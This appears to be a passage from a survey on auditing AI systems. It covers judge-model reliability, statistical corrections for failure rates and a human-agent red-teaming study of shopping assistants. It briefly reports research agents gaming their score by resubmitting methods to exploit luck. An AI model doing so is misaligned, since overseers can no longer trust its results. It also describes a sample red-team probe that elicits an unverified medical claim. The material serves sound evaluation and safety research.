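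One of the rejected translations was hard for everybody to judge. The textbook says that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. The translation is false, though it looks faithful, because Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity. The two judges gave the translation 6 and 10, and the three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

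Models can also catch things that experts miss. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used five models to look for faults in benchmarks. One benchmark had 50 bioinformatics tasks, 17 of which experts had already revised. Each model compared a task's instructions with its reference solution, scoring script and software environment. The experts' revisions addressed 24 separate issues. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly, and the five together identified 20.

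In one task, the instructions asked for "all significantly differentially expressed genes" but didn't mention that the reference solution dropped two samples. An agent that followed the instructions could get a different answer and lose the point. All five models flagged the omission, but the experts had not. Tu and colleagues suggest that whoever wrote the solution knew why the samples had to be dropped and so didn't notice that others wouldn't know. In another task, the experts had added a requirement to report a difference as a decimal rather than a percentage. The task's judge accepted both formats, so the change was arguably unnecessary.

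Together the models reported 383 findings across the 50 tasks, many of them duplicates. In under an hour, Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 that matched no expert revision. Most were warnings or minor clarifications, but 24 looked like real inconsistencies, which came down to five distinct problems. Treating the experts' revisions as the truth would have meant counting all five as false alarms.

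### When the target improves and the judge does not

A judge that works well on one generation of models can be very unreliable on the next. For six of the seven older systems that Zhang and colleagues compared, 71% to 100% of the translations GPT-5.2 rejected were real errors. But when it rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a review by newer models classified only 4 of them as errors. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 graded two translations differently even though Lean proved they were equivalent.

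GPT-5.2 need not have become any worse for this to happen. Let *e* be the share of the target's outputs that are wrong, *f* the share of good outputs that the judge rejects, and *m* the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

Suppose *f* and *m* are both 10%. If 30% of the target's outputs are wrong, 79% of the rejections are real errors. If only 1% are wrong, the figure drops to 8%, because nearly all the outputs are good and the judge still rejects 10% of those.

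The same should happen in safety audits. As target models get safer, the people who check flagged transcripts will spend more of their time on false alarms, and an uncorrected count of flags will increasingly overstate the failure rate. A better judge helps. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine rejected translations with access to Lean, and had GPT-6.1 Sol check its conclusions. On 69 rejected outputs that people had also labelled, this review agreed with the human majority 79.7% of the time, while pairs of human reviewers agreed with each other 69.6% to 74.6% of the time.

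### Clear and unclear measures of success

Anthropic researchers published two studies in August 2026 with seemingly conflicting results. In one, AI did better than experienced researchers at making models safer, but in the other it could barely tell which safety research was worth doing.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, in small open models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score on several benchmarks and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance the method had closed. The best methods scored 82% for deception but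 only 26% for flattery. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents with a human idea made no clear difference.

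Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not test an idea and improve it, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which also benefits from luck. Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting a method in the hope that luck would raise its score. None of the methods the study reported came from those attempts.

TASTE tested whether models could judge research proposals. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had rated at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of the pairs,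 and no other model was clearly better than chance.

With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so TASTE can't rank models precisely. A reader on the forum LessWrong also objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. Fable 5 did better with more effort, scoring 48% on its lowest setting and 60% on its highest.

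The contrast may arise because the agents had a clear definition of success. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to "well-characterized failures". Evidence from other work also fits this explanation. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 experts fixed research problems with measurable results, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with less than half the computing power for experiments. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly fail to choose better questions. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the forum writer frmsaul (2026) concludes that people can delegate tasks measured by an easily checked number but still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

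However, the agents also had feedback, which the judges in TASTE lacked. They could be wrong 149 times and still win, while a judge gets one attempt and never learns how the research turned out. Nobody has yet separated these two explanations, for instance by letting models run small pilot experiments before they judge a proposal. AIReg-Bench complicates the picture further, because Gemini matched the experts well even though compliance with the Act is a matter of interpretation, with no number to check. Gemini had the text of the relevant article to work from, so a detailed written standard may partly substitute for a measurable result.

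This suggests dividing an audit's verdicts by what the judge can check them against. A judge that has the product listing can tell whether a shopping assistant invented a specification, but it has much less to check against when deciding whether advice was irresponsible. Park and colleagues note that in online shopping, being helpful can directly conflict with being safe, and that the same behaviour may matter differently to buyers, sellers and the platform. A rubric can specify whose interests the judge should put first, but someone has to write that into it.

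### When people disagree

All these studies measure judges against people, who often disagree with each other. In TASTE, researchers' preferences before discussion matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The 77% figure applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues had selected for a confident verdict and a large gap.

They also recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the causes of disagreement. The table adds what might settle each one.

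| Cause of disagreement | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer writing |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| One did not know relevant earlier work | 9% | Reading that work |
| They had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Experiments, where possible |
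| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | No further facts |
| Other | 19% | |

The first four causes, which involve mistakes, gaps in knowledge or unclear material, accounted for 37% of the disagreement. An auditor should try to remove these causes before using human labels to check a judge. Discussion can help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Among researchers who were strongly confident, agreement with people outside the discussion rose from 59% to 68% afterwards. Across all confidence levels it fell from 53% to 49%, so discussion did not help those who were unsure.

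Disagreements that come from different expectations are harder to classify. Two researchers who disagree about whether a technique will work on larger models cannot both be right, but may have to wait years to find out who is. Until then, an average of their scores is a reasonable summary of what experts believe.

Averaging is much less suitable when raters differ in their values. Suppose raters judge a chatbot's joke about a religious fast. A fifth of them observe the fast, and 90% of these find the joke offensive, compared with 10% of the others. Only 26% of all raters object, so a majority vote labels the joke harmless. A judge model that matched the majority would be marked correct, although 90% of the raters who observe the fast disagree with that label. The auditor would learn more by reporting the two groups separately, and could then decide whether the company should accept a joke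 that offends most of one group.

Averages can hide errors and differences of interpretation too. In AIReg-Bench, three experts rated a credit-scoring system's compliance with the Act's article on risk management 1, 5 and 5. The median of 5 marks the system as very likely to comply, although one expert thought a breach very likely. That expert may have misread the excerpt or been the only one to spot the problem, and the median can't show which. Two experts, one consistently strict and the other consistently lenient, accounted for much of the variation in the dataset. Without them, the experts' agreement would have risen from 0.651 to 0.786. *AIReg-Bench* sensibly kept their ratings, because excluding people after seeing their answers can artificially raise agreement.

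The majority can also be wrong. Human reviewers had accepted two of the translations in which Zhang and colleagues' newer judges found errors, and a check in Lean confirmed that the judges were right. One translation had left out a condition the statement needed to be true. Reviewers also get tired, and someone who reads transcripts all day will probably miss more in the last hour than in the first. A judge model does not tire, but it can be inconsistent. In one case, GPT-5.2 scored two essentially identical translations 10 and 2.

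Human labels are still worth collecting, but auditors should treat them as evidence rather than as the answer. At least two people should label each transcript without seeing each other's verdicts or the AI judge's. Auditors in Park and colleagues' experiment often accepted an AI's assessment with little change. When two careful people disagree, a judge that disagrees with one of them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

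### Which errors better models could remove

Machines still get some judgements wrong, but this has become a weaker reason for having people judge every result. When they can check a verdict against a source, a proof or a detailed written standard, the best models can agree with a group of people about as well as those people agree with each other. Many of the remaining errors look fixable. Auditors can average out the effect of order, measure leniency, and replace a model judge when the models it assesses become too capable for it. Access to tools should also help, as Lean probably did in the review of translations.

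Models' poor judgment of what is important seems harder to fix. Agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 beat the researchers' ideas, yet on TASTE the model was not clearly better than chance. Training aimed at this skill might work, and Baig and colleagues offer their benchmark as a way to test it. But it would need labels from people who often disagree, so a model could end up reproducing the tastes of ten researchers in the UK and the US. Real outcomes, such as which proposals led to useful results, would be a better guide but take much longer to collect.

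The same limit applies to harm. An automated judge can learn from injuries and complaints which kinds of advice hurt people, and it might eventually predict this better than any human reviewer. It might also predict how different groups would rate a joke about fasting, perhaps more accurately than a small panel could. But the company would still have to decide whether its chatbot should tell the joke.

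## Estimating failure rates from many automated scores and a few human labels

A judge model can help an auditor estimate how often a system fails even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. People label a small random sample of the outputs, and the auditor compares their labels with the judge's verdicts and uses the difference to correct the failure rate calculated from all the verdicts. This can require little human work, but with a weak judge the corrected rate can be less reliable than an estimate based on the human labels alone.

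### High agreement, mostly false alarms

Suppose a company's chatbot has held 10,000 customer-service conversations, of which 400 (4%) are truly harmful. A judge model flags 80% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity). It leaves 95% of the harmless ones unflagged (its specificity) and wrongly flags the other 5%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 320 | 480 | 800 |
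| Judge does not flag it | 80 | 9,120 | 9,200 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The judge agrees with a perfectly accurate human reader on 94.4% of the conversations. But 60% of its flags are false, and it flags 8% of the conversations, twice the true rate of harm. A program that never flagged anything would agree with the reader more often, on 96% of the conversations.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

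kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge assigned its 800 flags at random, it and the reader would both label a conversation harmful in 0.08 × 0.04 = 0.32% of cases and harmless in 0.92 × 0.96 = 88.32%. Chance agreement is therefore 88.64%, and kappa is (0.944 − 0.8864) / (1 − 0.8864), or about 0.51, compared with 0 for the program that never flags anything.

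Kappa is harder to inflate than raw agreement, but the auditor can't use either figure alone to work out how far the flag rate is from the true harm rate. Another judge with 94.4% agreement could make all 560 of its errors by flagging harmless conversations, which would give a harm rate of 9.6%. A third could miss all 400 harmful conversations and wrongly flag 160 others, which would give a rate of 1.6%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can have high agreement and still be biased in this way. When they used Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of the questions in a knowledge test correctly, to grade the ten best models on that test, the ranking changed a great deal.

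### Correcting the flag rate

Some flags come from harmful conversations and the rest from harmless ones, so

flag rate = sensitivity × harm rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − harm rate).

In the example, this is 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.08. An auditor knows the flag rate and wants the harm rate. Solving the equation for it gives

harm rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 4%.

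This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models and add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the flag rate and the judge's error rates. The auditor needs human labels to estimate sensitivity and specificity, but may not need many. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used 164 labelled pairs to correct a model's verdicts on 65,704.

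When failures are rare, most flags come from harmless conversations, so a small error in the judge's estimated specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. If the auditor put the specificity at 97% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would rise from 4% to 6.5%. At 93% it would fall to 1.4%, and at 91% it would be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether the titles that models recommend exist in a given catalogue, had this problem. For its film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study sensibly kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

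No correction helps if the automated check never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand in *Catching One in Five*. An automated gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. A gate like this has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 100%, so the Rogan-Gladen formula divides zero by zero.

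In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the customer's cart or in how the agent confirmed orders, but the rubric had no category for such faults and the judge scored 113 of them under "brand voice". The scores did not affect the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. An auditor should therefore check which verdicts feed into the reported rate before trying to correct that rate.

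### Prediction-powered inference

If people label 500 of the 10,000 conversations at random, they will find only about 20 harmful ones, so the estimate of the judge's sensitivity will rest on 20 cases. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for scientific data, does not need sensitivity and specificity separately. It uses the labels to measure how far the judge's flag rate is from the truth on average, and subtracts the difference:

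estimate = judge's flag rate overall − (judge's flag rate in the sample − harm rate in the sample).

In a perfectly representative sample of 500 conversations, the judge flags 40 (8%) and people label 20 as harmful (4%). The judge overcounts by 4 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate is 8% − 4% = 4%.

The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample. With the 500 human labels alone, it is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500), or 0.88 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference also uses the judge's verdicts on the other 9,500 conversations, but its standard error is larger, at 1.08 points, so the auditor would have done better to use only the human labels.

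This happens because the method estimates the judge's errors from the sample, and the judge makes more errors (560) than there are harmful conversations (400). If the sample contains the expected 20 harmful conversations but, by chance, 50 flags instead of 40, the labels alone still give an estimate of 4%. Prediction-powered inference gives 2%, because it corrects for the judge's 6-point overcount in the sample.

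Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the judge's verdicts an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = harm rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the rest − flag rate in the sample).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With *n* labelled conversations and *N* others, the best weight is

λ = covariance of labels and flags / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of flags].

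The covariance is the share of conversations that are both harmful and flagged, minus the share expected by chance, or 0.032 − 0.04 × 0.08 = 0.0288. The variance is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. With 500 labels and 9,500 other conversations, λ is about 0.37. In the unlucky sample, the tuned method gives 4% + 0.37 × (8% − 10%), or about 3.3%, much closer to the truth than 2%. Its standard error is 0.74 points. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 690 human labels.

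The next table compares the methods using formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The last column assumes a better judge, which still catches 80% of harmful conversations but wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones.

| Method, with 500 random labels | Standard error, judge in the example | Standard error, better judge |
|---|---|---|
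| Human labels alone | 0.88 points | 0.88 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.41 points | 0.76 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | 1.08 points | 0.63 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.74 points | 0.57 points |

With the better judge and the tuned method, the 500 labels give an estimate about as precise as 1,170 labels would give on their own. This suggests choosing a judge by how much labelling it saves instead of how often it agrees with people. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) takes a similar approach, applying prediction-powered inference to evaluation.

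Dorner and his co-authors found that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no method of removing its bias can make the human labels worth more than twice their number, however many verdicts the judge provides. The judge in the example falls under this limit because it makes 560 errors while the chatbot fails only 400 times. The limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. In experiments, Dorner and his co-authors cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only when they used the best models to judge much weaker ones.

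The number of labels an auditor needs depends much more on the precision required than on the number of conversations. If the company had 100,000 conversations instead of 10,000, the same 500 labels would still give a standard error of about 0.74 points, although people would be reading 0.5% of the conversations instead of 5%. This is probably the best statistical argument for automating most of the scoring, and it also shows why more automated scores cannot make up for missing labels.

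*PPI++* claims that the tuned method will "always improve" on using labels alone. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that this holds only when there are enough labels, because the method has to estimate the best weight from the same small sample. For normally distributed data with *n* labels, the correlation between judge and labels must exceed 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.045 for 500. The correlation in the example is 0.54, so 500 labels are plenty, even though the threshold is only a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts. But a sample of 50 would contain about two harmful conversations, which is too few to estimate the weight reliably.

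Mani and colleagues also warn that using the same labels to choose the weight and to calculate the estimate tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the weight on one half of the labels and calculating the estimate on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates.

Real judges can be much weaker than the one in the example. Chen, Lu and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using fewer than 50 human votes per comparison. The tuned method's 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average. Those from the Rogan-Gladen correction were 76 to 96 points wide, covering most of the possible range. Without correction, the intervals in some comparisons never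 contained the true figure.

### Which conversations people should read

A company also needs to find the harmful conversations so that it can help the customers and fix the chatbot. At three minutes each, reading all 10,000 would take 500 hours. Reading only the 800 that the judge flagged takes 40 hours and finds 320 of the 400 harmful ones. The other 80 are among the 9,200 unflagged conversations, about one in 115, so somebody also has to read a random sample of those.

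Suppose reviewers read every flagged conversation and 500 random unflagged ones, which takes 65 hours. They can count the harm among the flagged conversations exactly and need to estimate only the harm among the unflagged ones. The standard error for the overall harm rate is about 0.4 percentage points. Reading 1,300 conversations at random would take the same 65 hours but give a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points and turn up only about 52 harmful conversations.

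The number of misses is still very uncertain, because 500 unflagged conversations contain only four or five harmful ones on average. If reviewers find four, the best estimate is 74 misses among the 9,200, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to 190. A company could narrow this range by reading more unflagged conversations. If its judge gives scores, it could instead read a larger share of the unflagged conversations with borderline scores, but it would have to give each of those less weight in the estimate to correct for sampling them more often.

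If reviewers find no harmful conversations in *n* random readings, the upper limit on the harmful share of unflagged conversations is about 3/*n*, as it is for chatbot tests without a failure. This is known as the rule of three. If a share *r* of the unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance that all *n* readings turn out harmless is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 readings without a harmful conversation, up to 1% of the unflagged conversations, or 92 of the 9,200, could still be harmful. In the example, with 80 misses, reviewers would have about a 7% chance of finding none of them in 300 readings.

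Zhang, Wang and Lei applied the rule to the coffee brand's gate, which caught none of 23 confirmed defects. Its true sensitivity for such defects could therefore be as high as 3/23, or 13%.

Under this rule, random reading is impractical for very rare failures. To show that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 leads to a serious injury, reviewers would have to read 30,000 conversations without finding a case, which would take 1,500 hours. Deliberately provoking such failures in tests is a better use of people's time.

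### When the correction misleads

Labelling 500 conversations takes 25 hours, so a company that updates its chatbot every week may want to reuse old labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works with old labels if the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, but prediction-powered inference can be biased if the rate of harm has changed. Suppose the labels come from an earlier version with a 10% harm rate, and the judge flagged 12.5% of that version's conversations, an overcount of 2.5 points. The new version has a true harm rate of 4%, and the judge flags 8% of its conversations. Untuned prediction-powered inference subtracts the old overcount and gives 5.5%. The tuned method is even less accurate here because it relies more on the old labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 4%. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its larger standard error.

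No method can safely reuse old labels if the judge's error rates change. Suppose the new version still does harm in 4% of conversations, but in subtler ways, so the judge catches only 40% of those conversations. The flag rate falls to 6.4%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates gives 1.9%. The company would wrongly conclude that harm had fallen by about half. Changed error rates can also make a system look worse than it is, as happened when GPT-5.2 judged translations by newer models and most of the errors it reported were its own mistakes.

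Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a judge's accuracy can vary with the system it judges. He used sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 when grading answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler used a single set of labels to correct the results for both models, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. He recommends measuring the judge's accuracy on each model separately before sharing labels between models. This greatly reduces the labelling an auditor saves at first, but the auditor can share labels later if the judge's accuracy proves stable across models.

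The sample also has to be random. If people label only the flagged conversations, they can measure how many flags are false but not how many harmful conversations the judge missed. Labelling only conversations that led to complaints would overstate the harm rate and leave out customers who never realised that the chatbot had misled them. Even a random sample may include too few conversations from small groups. If 5% of the conversations are in Tamil, only about 25 of the 500 labelled conversations will be, which is too few to tell whether the judge works in that language. The company would need a separate sample of Tamil conversations.

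All these methods treat the human labels as correct, and labeling mistakes matter more when failures are rare. If the true harm rate is about 4% and reviewers wrongly label 1% of harmless conversations as harmful, they overstate the rate by almost one percentage point, or about a quarter of its true value. A second, independent set of labels will reveal many of these mistakes.

Errors that people and the judge share are much harder to detect. Suppose another 100 conversations are harmful in a way that neither recognises, such as plausible but wrong advice about a medicine. The true harm rate is then 5%, but every method still gives about 4%. The judge's sensitivity appears to be 80% when it is really 64%. More labels from the same reviewers would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure. Showing reviewers the judge's verdict before they decide, as the labelling form in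 *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* did, can create shared errors. To find such errors, the company needs evidence from outside the labelling process, such as a pharmacist's review of the advice or reports from customers who followed it.

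## Sharing an audit between people and AI agents: what experiments show

An organisation that splits an audit between people and AI agents has to choose who does which part, in what order, and how much each sees of the other's work. One such choice is whether a labelling form displays the judge's verdict before the reviewer has decided. The case for splitting the audit depends on people being able to use the agents' help without giving up their own judgement. Researchers have tested whether auditors, recruiters, bankers and radiologists can do this, with mixed results.

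### Two older theories of dividing the work

Engineers and psychologists faced the problem of dividing work between people and machines long before language models. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, separates four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. In air traffic control, software can collect radar data and predict which flights will come too close, while a controller chooses how to redirect them. The three researchers wanted designers to consider first how a given degree of automation affects a person's workload, grasp of the situation, alertness and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. On these grounds, they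 were more willing to automate gathering and analysis than high-risk decisions.

An audit has the same four functions. Running test conversations gathers information, flagging suspicious replies analyses it, ruling that a reply is a failure is a decision, and filing the report or blocking a release is an action. Separating these functions shows how easily an organisation can automate a decision without meaning to. An organisation that uses a judge model to sort transcripts by how suspicious they look has automated the analysis. If the model's scores go into the report unless somebody objects, the organisation has largely automated the decision too, even though a person is nominally in charge.

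The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge was more pessimistic. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be hardest. The operator also gets less practice at the ordinary work that would have prepared them for it. A company usually installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) quotes her conclusion: "The human monitor has been given an impossible task."

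Unlike Bainbridge's operators, auditors can reread a transcript without risking an accident in the meantime, but her point about practice still applies to them. Reading 200 transcripts a week, most of them dull, teaches an auditor what a normal reply looks like. If auditors read only the 20 that a judge model could not settle, they get harder cases and have less to compare them with.

### Six roles in one audit

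Park and colleagues designed a workflow for auditing shopping assistants. They took its roles from earlier research on audits by ordinary users, then met 15 times over four months with three industry practitioners to decide which roles to give to agents. Each role is automated, augmented or reserved for people, and nobody has to review each output from an automated role.

| Role | Allocation | How it works |
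|---|---|---|
| Explore: choose what to send to the target | Augmented | An agent suggests three messages, and the auditor uses, edits or ignores them |
| Inspect: read the reply and decide whether to go on | Reserved | The auditor works alone |
| Reflect: identify failures | Augmented | An agent called the Detector flags a possible failure with a category and risk level, and the auditor confirms or dismisses it |
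| Report: write up the finding | Augmented | An agent drafts three or four sentences, and the auditor edits and submits them |
| Synthesize: combine many reports | Automated | An agent groups them by attack, failure and product |
| Review: decide which findings matter | Reserved | The company's practitioners work from the grouped reports |

In one example, the first agent suggests writing as a shopper who wants a supplement to manage their mother's blood sugar because she can't afford her medication. If the assistant recommends a herbal product and says it helps with blood sugar, the Detector flags an unverified medical claim. The auditor then decides whether the claim is a failure and how serious it is.

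Park and colleagues present this allocation as one reasonable choice among several. In terms of Parasuraman's model, "reflect" is the riskiest role because the Detector gives the auditor a verdict, a category and a severity for each sentence it flags, which is very close to a finished decision.

### What changed when agents helped

In February 2026, 71 students tested the workflow in a university class. Most had never attacked a chatbot before. Each spent 12 minutes looking for failures with the three agents and 12 minutes without them, and about half used the agents first. The students chose their own products and targets. The table compares the results. A probe is one message meant to provoke a failure.

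| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful probes, all auditors | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Attack strategies per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories per auditor | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Failure types per auditor | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Probes that auditors rated high or critical | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

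The differences in success and coverage are too large to attribute to chance, except for the number of failure types, which barely changed. But only 30 students had a higher success rate with the agents. Six had a lower one, and the other 35 found nothing in either session.

The agents helped individuals more than they helped the group. Even without agents, the 71 students together tried every attack strategy on the list, but only two or three students used some of them. The median number of students using each strategy was 10 without agents and 21.5 with them. This matters most to a company that can afford only a few auditors, since a large and varied group may try the same range of strategies without agents.

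Students disagreed about the suggested messages. Twenty-four said that the suggestions led them to attacks they might not have imagined, while ten thought their own messages were more creative or effective. Six noticed that the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, including one who began to write in the agent's style. Nearly half of the students sent only suggested messages, and 30% sent none of the suggestions.

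The clearest sign that students relied on the agents is that they submitted 150 of 160 draft reports without changing a word. One student recalled feeling more connected to the reports from the unassisted session, and said of the assisted one, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The setting probably encouraged this, since students had 12 minutes to find as many failures as possible and faced no consequences for a careless report. A professional who has to sign the report might take more care, or might take less after reviewing many drafts.

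### Why 275 flags produced only 51 successes

The Detector flagged 275 of the 310 assisted probes (89%). The auditor recorded the same category of failure as the Detector on 264 of these, and the same severity on 222. Only 51 probes count as successes, even though the auditor and the Detector appear to agree that the shopping assistant failed on most of them.

The gap comes partly from how Park and colleagues scored success. GPT-5.2 read each auditor's reflection and final report and extracted whether the auditor had concluded that the attack worked. It was instructed not to form its own view, and nobody independent judged the assistant's replies. The 51 successes are therefore the probes where, by GPT-5.2's reading, the auditor wrote that the assistant had failed.

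The category and severity were separate entries, and auditors may often have used them to describe a probe's aim. For example, a student who tried to extract another customer's address and was refused could still file the attempt under privacy. The severity ratings support this explanation, since auditors rated 133 assisted probes high or critical, and at least 82 of those did not count as successes. Without agents, 35 probes received such ratings and only 11 succeeded.

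If this is right, the matching categories are weak evidence of whether auditors accepted the Detector's verdicts. The auditors may even have rejected most of them. By their account, at most 51 of the 275 flags (19%) were correct. Several students complained about false alarms, and one said the Detector "wanted to over report".

But the unedited reports seem inconsistent with this explanation. The drafting agent worked from the Detector's verdict, so if the Detector flagged the usual 89% of these cases, roughly 130 of the 150 unedited drafts would have described a failure, and GPT-5.2 should have counted most of them as successes. Perhaps the students' reflections contradicted the reports they had just submitted, or perhaps GPT-5.2 undercounted. Park and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

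This leaves the size of the headline improvement uncertain. Success rose even on the messages that students wrote themselves, from 4.4% without agents to 12.9% with them. Students may have learned from the suggestions, as some reported. But the same rise would appear if the Detector, which raises an alarm 89% of the time, made people readier to call a reply a failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks and looser judging could both have contributed, and suggest having experts rejudge the conversations without knowing which version produced them. With 558 probes, that would take a few days. They could also run the Detector on the 248 unassisted probes, whose auditors never saw its output, and check how often its categories match theirs. If the match rate there were also near 96%, the high rate on assisted probes would not be evidence of automation bias.

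The experiment has other limits. Students tested mostly single messages, although some failures develop only over a long conversation. All three agents were introduced together, so nobody can tell which one caused which effect. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weak model by late 2026 standards, with its reasoning switched off. A better Detector should raise fewer false alarms, which would make accepting its verdicts safer and probably also more tempting.

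### What the people who receive the reports wanted

Park and colleagues then showed the students' audit records to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems at or with the same online marketplace. In hour-long interviews, the four wanted to know much more than how many failures the audit had found:

- **Coverage:** what the auditors had tested and who they were, since a category without failures may be one that nobody tried.
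- **Origin:** how each finding came about, including why an agent had suggested a particular message.
- **Replay:** whether they could run the same attack again after a fix, under the same conditions.
- **Checks on the agents:** whether the suggested attacks were up to date and varied, and how far to trust the Detector.

The last demand changes the job. As one practitioner put it, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." If an audit finds fewer failures in a newer version of a chatbot, the chatbot may have improved, but the Detector may also have changed or the suggested attacks may have become outdated. Park and colleagues therefore recommend recording which version of each agent took part, what it produced, and what the auditor accepted or altered. Such a record would also have made the 275 flags much easier to interpret.

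The practitioners also disagreed about what to look at first. One started with the most frequent failures, another with the most severe, and a third with privacy and fairness failures, which her team would escalate even if they were rare. They all had the same grouped reports, so their disagreement supports leaving the final review to people, or at least to an organisation's stated priorities. But four people around one marketplace are a narrow basis for general rules.

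*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) described AdaTest++, an earlier tool that gave the AI a smaller role. A language model proposes tests on request, and the person decides whether the target passed. For example, a person could ask for sarcastic film reviews to see whether a program that rates the mood of a text misread them. The tool turned the habits of six experts into reusable prompts, showed which topics the person had already covered, and added a "Not Sure" button so that people could revisit a case instead of judging it hastily. Industry practitioners used it to find failures on 26 topics in two commercial systems, one of them GPT-3. The study was mainly qualitative, so we can't tell from it how much the tool helped.

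### People who oversee algorithms outside audits

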